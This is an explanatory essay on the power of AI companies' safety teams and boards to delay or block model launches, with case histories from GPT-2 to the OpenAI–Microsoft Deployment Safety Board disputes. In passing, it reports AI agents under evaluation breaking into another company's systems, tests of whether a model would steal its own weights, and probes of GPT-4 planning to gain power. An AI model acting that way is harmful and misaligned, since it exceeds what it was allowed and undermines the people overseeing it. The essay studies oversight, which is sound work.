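# The power of AI companies' safety teams to delay or block model launches

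## How a model gets released, and what it means to block it

AI companies test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A company's safety team runs these tests and builds protections against what it finds. Most of the concern is with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Since 2023 the larger developers have also published safety frameworks, which are company rules on which abilities require which protections and on who decides. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections or a halt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting a planned deployment in nine and for halting development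 in eight.

A condition for halting a model does not specify who halts it. Who halts it depends on how far the model has moved from its first training run toward its launch, when people outside the company can use it.

### From the training run to the public

A model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In practice, only the executives who assigned the computers to a pretraining run can stop it. A company that stops must often still pay for hardware it committed to years ahead, while its rivals keep training. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the developer Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. They argue that a company pausing alone could fall years behind without making anyone safer. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a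 model's abilities exceeded the company's means of controlling it, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often by writing and running code, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A model with real hacking skill can do damage at this stage, before it is released. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped this kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after agents under evaluation had broken into another company's systems and early evidence suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports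 that the company's new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. People lower in the company can also stop work at this stage. If a top-priority alarm goes off and the safety, security and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

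The company's own staff and systems then start using the model. This internal deployment can begin weeks before a launch, and sometimes happens without one. Anthropic used to allow it as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, it first blocked internal use for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a small group ran about a dozen sets of checks at once, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights (the files that make up the model). The group wrote a single recommendation, research leadership reviewed it, and the company lifted the block on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model. The worst behaviour appeared later, during monitored use by staff. Anthropic blamed this partly on the short testing window, which had led testers to focus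 on the most blatant failures.

So the safety staff recommended and the research leaders decided. If they had refused, the company would have lost some days of work with its best tool, but no customer was waiting for it. The problem with this stage is that nobody outside the company was watching. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases. A public launch draws scrutiny that can push a company to fix problems, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no comparable outside check on internal use, even though internal models help to build later public ones. Laws are beginning to cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review their protections before using a model extensively in-house, and *What Should Frontier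 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several rules that require private reports. It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

Safety testing runs alongside all of this. Developers test snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Some tests use a version without safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Slow tests have to start early. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming (attempts to get dangerous help from the model) and its trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. It then relied on automated tests to argue that the finished model had comparable abilities. A company publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities,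 risks and tests.

Most of the formal rights in the frameworks apply at the end of testing, between the final results and the launch date. Outside testers, including some government bodies, also take part, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they can look and warn but cannot stop anything. A halt at this point mainly causes delay, which can be expensive. When OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two companies might end up on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

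A company can also release the model to a few outsiders first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It said in a footnote that its safety framework had not required this restriction. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a while, but could still release the model more widely later.

Anthropic took that option in June 2026 with a newer model, launched in two forms. It offered the public Claude Fable 5, which has filters that hand risky requests to a weaker model, and offered vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those filters removed. Within days the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to do this. Anthropic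 could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that officials had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow way around its safeguards. Customers got access back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

After a launch, either the company or a government can stop a model, but doing so hurts customers as well as the company. If the company has published the model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can undo the launch, because the company can't switch off the downloaded copies.

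### Kinds of power and kinds of outcome

People who "review" a launch may hold very different powers. The weakest is advisory review: the decision-maker must hear the reviewers' conclusions but need not follow them. A sign-off right is much stronger. Under it, a launch cannot proceed until a named person or body approves. Google DeepMind's framework contains a rule of this type, since a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds goes out only after a governance body has judged the safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.)

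A veto is the power of one person or body to stop a launch that others want. Anyone with a sign-off right has a veto, because withholding approval stops the launch. But someone can have a veto without a sign-off right. A head of safety might have the right to forbid any launch while no rule obliges the company to ask first, in which case the launch goes ahead unless they object. Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate the stronger arrangement, a sign-off right, with the countdown to a rocket launch, in which a controller polls every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, whether or not the objector persuades the others.

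A power of reversal is a right to undo someone else's decision, and it has no effect unless its holder uses it. Company boards tend to have this kind of power. For example, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief a board committee on the safety tests for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company addressed their concerns.

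Informal influence requires none of these rights. It comes from trust, from expertise the company cannot easily replace, or from the threat to resign or go public. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) argues that internal review boards depend on it heavily. Management can disband such a board, the board cannot enforce its decisions, and members who give unwelcome advice have little protection, so its influence depends on good relationships with management. An outside body can bind the company by contract, but it learns less about what happens inside, and few companies are likely to agree to such an arrangement.

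A company's written rules show who has formal power over launches, but those people may not have the most influence. An adviser whose advice the chief executive always follows has more say than someone whose approval is required but who fears being fired for withholding it.

After a review, a company may launch the model unchanged, release it conditionally (with added safeguards, fewer features or fewer users), delay it, or cancel it for good. Fable 5, released with filters, and Mythos Preview, released to a short list of partners, were both conditional releases. A conditional release often includes a hidden delay, since safeguards take time to build. An unchanged launch is the hardest outcome to interpret from outside, because the reviewers may have found nothing, or they may have found something serious and been overruled. A high number of cancelled launches does not prove that a safety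 team is strong, because problems may have gone uncaught earlier in the process. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to measure how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

### A dangerous result on Monday, a launch on Thursday

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Thursday. The chief executive has approved the date, and a rival is launching the week after. On Monday a tester finds that the model, given ordinary software tools, can break into a well-defended network with no human help. The result might be a fluke of the test set-up, but checking properly would take until the following Monday.

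What happens next depends on the rule the company works under. Here are four.

| Rule | Kind of power | Who must act to stop the launch | If nobody acts by Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only advise | Advisory review | The chief executive | The model launches |
| Every reviewer must sign | Sign-off right | Nobody; one missing signature is enough | No launch |
| The chief executive decides and the board may reverse | Power of reversal | A majority of the board | The model launches |
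| A partner company's board must approve | Sign-off right held outside the company | Nobody; the missing approval is enough | No launch |

Reviewers who can only advise might send the chief executive a memo recommending a week's delay. The chief executive asks whether they are sure, and they say they are not. The launch goes ahead, perhaps with an extra filter. The reviewers can do nothing more under the rule, and the company can truthfully say that it consulted them.

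If every reviewer must sign, the same doubt can delay the launch. When two reviewers sign and the third wants to wait for the repeat test, the company has to satisfy the third, who does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The chief executive can offer a safeguard good enough to win the signature, which turns the delay into a conditional release. The chief executive can also bypass the objection without addressing it, by replacing the reviewer or declaring the model a minor update that needs no signatures. The strength of a sign-off right therefore depends on the rules about who appoints the signatories and which launches need their approval.

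A board that can reverse the decision has more authority than any reviewer but, in this case, less effect. It first has to learn of the result, which the chief executive's briefing may barely mention. Then it has to meet before the launch on Thursday, and a majority has to be willing to overrule the chief executive it appointed, on evidence that may turn out to be wrong. If the board doesn't meet until Friday, it can only order the recall of a model that customers are already using.

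The partner company's board is harder to pressure, since its members do not owe their jobs to the AI company's chief executive. But they know only what the AI company sends them, and a partner that sells products built on the model also loses money from a delay. The AI company might also launch without asking. A partner whose own servers run the model might be able to block that. Otherwise, the partner can only complain about a broken contract after the model is released.

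The last column of the table matters as much as the job titles. When results in the final week suggest a model is dangerous, they are usually uncertain, people are busy, and the easiest thing for anyone to do is nothing. Under two of these rules, the model launches if nobody acts. A junior reviewer whose signature is required can hold back a model by not signing, even if a board with full legal authority would let it through by failing to meet. If a veto replaced the required signatures, the model would launch unless someone objected in time.

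There are good arguments against making "no launch" the default. It delays safe models along with dangerous ones, and every day of delay gives management a reason to narrow the rule or pick signatories who will approve launches. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want stronger stopping powers, concede that a low threshold for stopping disrupts safe work and that people who face too much personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend. A reviewer worried about blame may reject every model or approve any model that meets the checklist.

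At the invented company, the rules are known and everyone follows them. Neither can be assumed at a real company, which leaves three questions. The first is whether the rights of safety staff bind when they are contested, with a launch date set and a chief executive who wants to go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The second is whether a launch is changed in practice by a formal right, a persuasive colleague, a resignation or a government order. The third is how anyone outside the company could know.

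## Early decisions to hold models back, 2019–2022

AI companies began delaying models for safety reasons before they had published any rules about who could block a launch. Research leaders and executives made the first such decisions, acting on their own worries or those of colleagues they trusted.

### GPT-2, released in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a few opening lines coherently for a page or more, though it often needed several tries and sometimes described fires burning under water. AI researchers at the time usually published their code and trained model along with the paper. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company instead withheld the training code, the data and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the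 internal numbers that training adjusts), and released a version less than a tenth as large. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

OpenAI held GPT-2 back voluntarily. Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff for *Artefacts of Intelligence* and found that the decision grew out of colleagues trying the model and comparing notes. In 2018, people were already telling one senior employee not to release it before the November midterm elections. Around the end of that year, the same employee used the model to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and posted samples for colleagues, who became more alarmed. OpenAI's policy team played a leading part in the staged release, but senior researchers, including Dario Amodei, Alec Radford and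 Ilya Sutskever, also put their names to the announcement.

The dangers of this model were only part of the motive. OpenAI's staff expected later models to be much riskier and wanted the field to practise withholding models while the stakes were low. In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related design and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. OpenAI's staff also wanted to move first because they assumed Google would release such models in the normal way.

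In May OpenAI released the next size up, shared the larger versions with selected partners, and called the approach "staged release". It was meant to give people time to study each version before a bigger one came out. A third version followed in August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then OpenAI had some evidence about the risks. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" that misuse was happening.

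Holding the model back had also stopped achieving much, because other people were copying it. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Google had given him free computing worth about $43,000. Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with superintelligent AI, told him that this model hardly mattered, whereas a norm of letting a laboratory take its time might matter a great deal later. Leahy kept his copy private. (It turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2 anyway.)

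OpenAI could ask other developers to hold back similar models but could not make them, and some released theirs without consulting it first. Two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, and the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because roughly four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded something comparable. The senior OpenAI employee conceded to Shevlane that the copies contributed to the decision to release the full model. Publicly, OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan, even though larger models were now available, to give other developers a complete example to learn from.

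### Precaution or publicity

Many researchers disliked how OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019. EFF, a digital-rights group, warned that month about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up, and some scientists were annoyed that reporters had tried the model before they could. Six months later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some saw the decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

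According to Shevlane, the suspicion was hard to shake partly because a company has to justify holding a model back by arguing that the model can do something new. In a field where people compete for credit, that sounds like boasting. The interviews suggest that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried, though they also wanted attention because they were trying to change how the field published its work. The company spent nine months on partner studies and partial releases after making headlines in February, which also suggests that it wanted more than publicity.

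A better objection is that OpenAI misjudged the danger. From June 2020, it offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API, which let customers send requests to a model on the company's own servers. OpenAI could therefore start with a few users, watch what they did and cut off abusers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had capped the length of the model's answers because it feared long fake articles, but a pilot study then found that such caps made little difference to how often users broke the rules.

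Clark reached a similar verdict about GPT-2 in the newsletter *Import AI* in June 2024, after moving to Anthropic. He argued that OpenAI had predicted the right kinds of misuse but expected them far too soon, and had run too few experiments to support its claims. He suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. He also doubted that anyone could have contained the technology for long. He estimated that a model that cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 cost about $250 five years later.

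In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution", suited to an outdated belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. The company now preferred to release models step by step and learn from their use. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company had released GPT-2 step by step too, and that nobody had based the plan on a sudden jump. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage thought the new account set a burden of proof under which the company would "just keep shipping" unless staff had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

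Brundage's view of the history is more convincing, since the staged release did let OpenAI learn from each version. His worry about the burden of proof matters more for safety staff. In 2019 OpenAI held a model back on a suspicion. If a company later decides that such a delay was a mistake, the next employee with only a suspicion will find it harder to get one.

### Google's refusal to release LaMDA

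Companies could hold models back more easily than universities, because managers can forbid publication. After GPT-2, several companies held models back. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 and published the code but not the model. The senior OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad press. Microsoft did not share the 17-billion-parameter model it announced in early 2020. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk but followed OpenAI's release policy out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it.

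Google held back a chatbot called Meena for about three years, despite pressure from its own engineers. Daniel De Freitas had started it as a side project, and his team wanted to release it, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done. Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a former product manager quoted in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. When Google described Meena publicly in January 2020, it said it was still weighing the risks and might make the model available in the coming months.

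Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, joined Daniel De Freitas's chatbot project at Google, which the team renamed LaMDA. The two pushed Google to give outside researchers access, tried to get LaMDA into the Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly turned them down. When they prepared to leave, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked them to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded a company that released its own chatbots the following year.

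Google came close to releasing LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, said the company dropped the idea after his claims that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy. That August, Google let people in the United States sign up for early access to a narrow LaMDA app that produced lists of suggestions, according to the encyclopedia site EncycloReader.

It is hard to tell how much of this was about safety. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons". Current and former employees told reporters that executives also feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Gizmodo reported that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of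 Google's AI division, argued to staff that mistakes could damage users' trust in Google's other products, a problem that a startup with little to lose did not have.

Competition led Google to end its refusal to release a chatbot. In February 2023 it announced its own, Bard, and said there was now so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

### Claude in 2022

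Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. The company disclosed in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic held its model back because it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress and was wary of showing what the most advanced models could do. It did not argue that Claude would harm its users. By March 2023, it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

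This kind of restraint depends on what rivals do. Once another company has shown the public a comparable chatbot, a company that withholds its own no longer slows anyone down, so it loses its reason to wait even if its model is no safer than before.

Some critics argued that Claude was still ahead of anything the public could use when Anthropic began to release it, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up the race between them. Several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and other critics think that work did far more to start the race than delaying one chatbot could do to slow it. Anthropic's account doesn't settle the matter. It came out only after the delay ended, and it doesn't mention anyone at the company who wanted to launch sooner.

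### Testing GPT-4 before its launch

OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 between the end of its training and its launch in March 2023. Microsoft also tried the model out in India during that time. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* describes how OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for ways the model could fail or do harm. They checked whether it invented facts, gave biased answers, could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, or could plan to gain power for itself.

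Where testing revealed bad behaviour, OpenAI trained the model further, using people's ratings to make it more likely to give good answers. This reduced the problems but did not remove them. According to OpenAI's own system card, the finished model would still agree to write a program rating people's attractiveness by gender and race. The Alignment Research Center, which had tested for the more exotic risks, called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". Another tester, Aviv Ovadya, concluded that this sort of probing could not be enough by itself.

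As outsiders, the testers could warn OpenAI but could not hold the model back. The company decided when the remaining faults were tolerable. No outside standard would have helped the testers either. The US government's standards agency had published a risk framework that January, which advised developers to make "go/no-go" decisions but let them choose how much risk to accept.

GPT-4's testing was therefore closer to a conditional release than to the decision to withhold GPT-2. The outside experts' advice was enough to change the released model because OpenAI had allowed time for it and was willing to act on their findings.

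### Cheap delays and willing leaders

As far as these companies could see at the time, they had little to lose by waiting. OpenAI had no product that depended on GPT-2. Google earned its money from a search business that a chatbot might damage, and Anthropic had no public chatbot whose users might leave. GPT-4 fits this pattern less well, since ChatGPT became a sensation while OpenAI was still testing the newer model. But OpenAI was ahead of its competitors, so waiting a few more months probably seemed acceptable. Google learned later how much its caution had hurt it, after two of its leading chatbot engineers had left and Microsoft was promoting itself as the leader in AI search.

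The leaders also shared the concern, or had their own reasons to wait. OpenAI's policy staff had real influence over GPT-2, but the researchers they sought to influence were becoming alarmed by the same samples. Anthropic's delay followed from a company-wide view about AI progress. The only open dispute over a launch was at Google, where the engineers wanted to release the chatbot and the executives refused. This shows that Google's executives could stop a launch, but not whether safety staff could have stopped one that Pichai wanted.

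In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at the company, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models such as LaMDA. Gebru said that Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining to colleagues by email. Google denied firing her and said that the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021, after she had left, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference.

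## The OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board, 2021–2023

The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic decided for themselves to hold back GPT-2, LaMDA and the first Claude. In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up a more formal check, a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, supplied the computers OpenAI trained its models on and built the models into its own products, so either company could release a new model to the public.

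The idea of a second approver predated OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. In an October 2015 email, while planning OpenAI with Elon Musk, Sam Altman proposed a "Safety Board" of the two of them, with perhaps three more members within a year, and called it the "second key" for releases. The email appears in *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026), a list of documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

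Musk claimed in that suit that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Some of the former OpenAI executives and directors who testified at the trial described how the company had treated the DSB. Most of the other evidence comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, and from an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026.

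### How the review was meant to work

Microsoft described the DSB in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in late 2023. It said the two companies had set up the process in 2021 because they foresaw a need for a thorough safety review before release, well before any law or outside commitment required one. AGORA's archived copy, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), dates the paper to 26 October 2023 and classes it as a private company's proposal.

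OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review. A model that crossed one was to go to the DSB before it was first released or built into a product. Staff at the two companies prepared a file for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, drawing on attempts to make the model misbehave and, where appropriate, on outside testing. The review also covered the model's capabilities, which a developer often does not fully know when training ends. According to Microsoft, several frontier models, including GPT-4, had been through this process.

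Microsoft then carried out its own review of the finished product, where it could add protections and measure whether they worked. In Bing Chat, the chatbot built into its search engine, these included content filters, links to sources and a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation. The model still had to pass the joint review, even if the product passed Microsoft's.

Microsoft's description of the DSB leaves out how many members each company had and how disagreements were resolved, and the DSB's power depended on both. If every member had to agree, each company could veto the other's launches. If a majority was enough and the companies had equal numbers, a tie would have blocked a launch, but one member changing sides could have allowed it. If the two chief executives settled disputes, the DSB was only advisory. Accounts of the later disputes refer to the DSB's "approval" or "clearance",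 and people at OpenAI evidently thought a model needed it. This suggests that launches required the DSB's sign-off, but outsiders cannot be sure without the written rules.

It is also unclear how demanding the reviews were. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, gave a deposition (sworn testimony recorded before a trial) that the jury later watched. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reported that Toner compared making AI models to alchemy, and that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Toner described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies that the methods still had flaws but that the reviews were taking place and improving.

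OpenAI's own board of directors, which was separate from the DSB, governed the nonprofit that controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom. The directors learned mostly from Altman what the DSB had or had not approved. All three disputes described below concern what somebody told a colleague or a director about the DSB.

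### The test on Bing users in India

In late 2022, while OpenAI was still testing GPT-4 before its public release, Microsoft reportedly tried an early version on Bing users in India without telling them and without the DSB's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. These claims come from an article by Farrow and Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and a study of internal documents, as summarized in the Indian outlet Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

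Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Because Microsoft had good reason to stand by its denial if it could, the reversal is stronger evidence that GPT-4 was used than anonymous sources would be. It is unclear why the first answer was wrong. Shaw may have repeated what colleagues mistakenly told him, which would mean that the company had no reliable record of where an unreleased model had been running.

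The confirmation, as Madhyamam reports it, is about the use of GPT-4. The claim that Microsoft skipped the DSB rests on other evidence, from more than one source. Hagey's book, which draws on insiders, also includes the claim, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a published excerpt.

Microsoft's paper for the British summit does not contradict this. The company wrote that GPT-4 had gone through the joint review but did not say when, so the review could have taken place after the Indian test. In the same paper, Microsoft presented Bing Chat as an example of careful practice, with many rounds of testing before a limited preview and a gradual release. It did not mention the people in India who had used GPT-4 before the preview.

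Microsoft may have believed that its own checks were enough. *Governing AI*, a policy paper the company addressed to India in 2023, reports that it had completed roughly 600 reviews of sensitive uses of AI since 2019. If one of those reviews covered Bing, the people running the Bing test could have thought they had permission. That is only a guess, and it would not explain why they went ahead against OpenAI's advice.

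It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. According to Madhyamam, nobody told OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Yet someone at the company had advised against it, and the New Yorker and Hagey both criticise Altman for not telling the directors, which makes sense only if he had found out. These accounts would be consistent if OpenAI's staff argued against a proposed test and its leaders learned afterwards that Microsoft had run it anyway.

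Altman did not tell the directors about the breach when they met, and someone told McCauley about it informally after the meeting. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who worked at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

About a year later, the Indian test was among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). Altman is the only person known to have suffered for the breach, and it was for keeping quiet about the test, which his company had advised against. At the trial, Microsoft's lawyers distanced the company from these events. Lopatto noted that whenever they questioned a witness, it was to establish that Microsoft had not been there.

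### Three features and one approval

That same winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the DSB had approved only one. Hagey reported this, and Farrow and Marantz later described the same dispute.

If the account is right, the DSB ruled on individual features as well as whole models. Reviewing features makes sense because a new feature can change how dangerous a system is even when the underlying model stays the same. For example, a model that can send emails and buy things for a user can do harm that a model limited to answering questions cannot. But reviewing features also creates more approvals to track, which makes it easier to lose count of them or to deliberately obscure how many there were.

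Altman's statement may have an innocent explanation. The DSB might have agreed to all three features in principle and attached conditions to two of them, and Altman might have simplified this to "approved". He might also have been repeating what someone else had told him. The documents Toner obtained would show whether either explanation is possible. Both are less plausible because Altman was speaking to the people whose job was to oversee him, on the subject where they most needed precision.

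The witnesses were not neutral. Toner voted to dismiss Altman, and much of the New Yorker's wider case against him came from memos by colleagues including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) pointed out that both later founded their own AI companies. Farrow and Marantz called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Toner's claim is stronger than most of those allegations because it can be checked against approval records and does not depend on anyone's opinion of Altman's character.

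The claim is also narrower than it can sound. It is about what Altman told the directors. It does not establish that OpenAI released the two other features without approval, and it is even a little encouraging about the DSB. A body that approved everything put before it would not have left two features out of three without approval. (They may simply have been waiting their turn.)

Had Toner accepted Altman's summary, she and the other directors would have believed that the safety process was complete.

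### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023, less than two weeks after the date of Microsoft's paper on the DSB. The best evidence about GPT-4 Turbo's review comes from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who would normally have been responsible for getting a model ready to launch.

In a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had said OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the DSB. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, and found that Kwon's and Altman's accounts "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been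 telling the truth.

Neither of these reports names the model. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo named it the next day, when he contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. McCauley made a similar allegation about the same model in her deposition. The claims are so similar that they almost certainly concern the same episode. Some coverage of the trial confused this episode with the Indian test, which happened about a year earlier and involved a different version of GPT-4.

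Murati's evidence is credible because it is first-hand and sworn, and because it includes a check with Kwon, the one person who could say what the lawyers had decided. OpenAI's defenders could allege bias, since Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, but lying in a deposition is a crime and Kwon could have contradicted the story. Murati could not testify directly to Altman's state of mind. Altman might have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon or spoken to a different lawyer.

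The evidence that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review altogether is weaker. Murati's quoted testimony is about a false statement, but she checked with the general counsel and might then have sent the model to the DSB. The claim that OpenAI released it unreviewed comes from Molo, who presented it as something he expected to prove while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour for his opinion on how nonprofits should behave, not to establish what had happened. Assuming Molo was right, Schizer told the jury, a board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive even if the model turned out to be safe.

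Schizer's reasoning is sound, whatever one thinks of the fee. Nobody can tell in advance whether a review will prove vital or unnecessary. If the chief executive can skip it whenever he feels sure of the model, the company is relying on his judgement, which it set up the DSB to avoid doing.

OpenAI generally responded to the trial evidence by saying that Musk had sued mainly to damage a leading competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may well be true, but it doesn't bear on whether Murati was telling the truth. The jury's verdict doesn't settle this either, because jurors had to decide whether OpenAI had wronged Musk by moving away from its original mission, and they could reject that claim while believing everything they heard about the DSB.

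### Why a joint board could be bypassed

On paper, the Deployment Safety Board was stronger than most internal reviews, because neither company could fire the other's representatives for refusing to approve a model. OpenAI objected to Microsoft's plan in late 2022, but the objection had no effect.

Microsoft could test GPT-4 on the public in India without the DSB's approval mainly because it had both the model and the servers to run it. OpenAI built its models on Microsoft's Azure servers, and Microsoft needed early access to prepare products, so it already had GPT-4 by the time the model was ready for the DSB. Altman's 2015 phrase "second key" suggests a lock that one person cannot open alone, but the DSB's approval was a decision recorded in a document, and Microsoft's servers could run the model without it.

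The companies could have built a technical block so that, for instance, Microsoft's systems refused all requests from the public until a named person at each company had entered an approval. This would have prevented a team from starting a test too early through carelessness, but not on purpose, because the engineers able to remove the block also worked for Microsoft. A simpler measure might have achieved more. If the servers had automatically notified OpenAI's directors whenever an unreviewed model began answering the public, McCauley would not have had to learn of it by chance.

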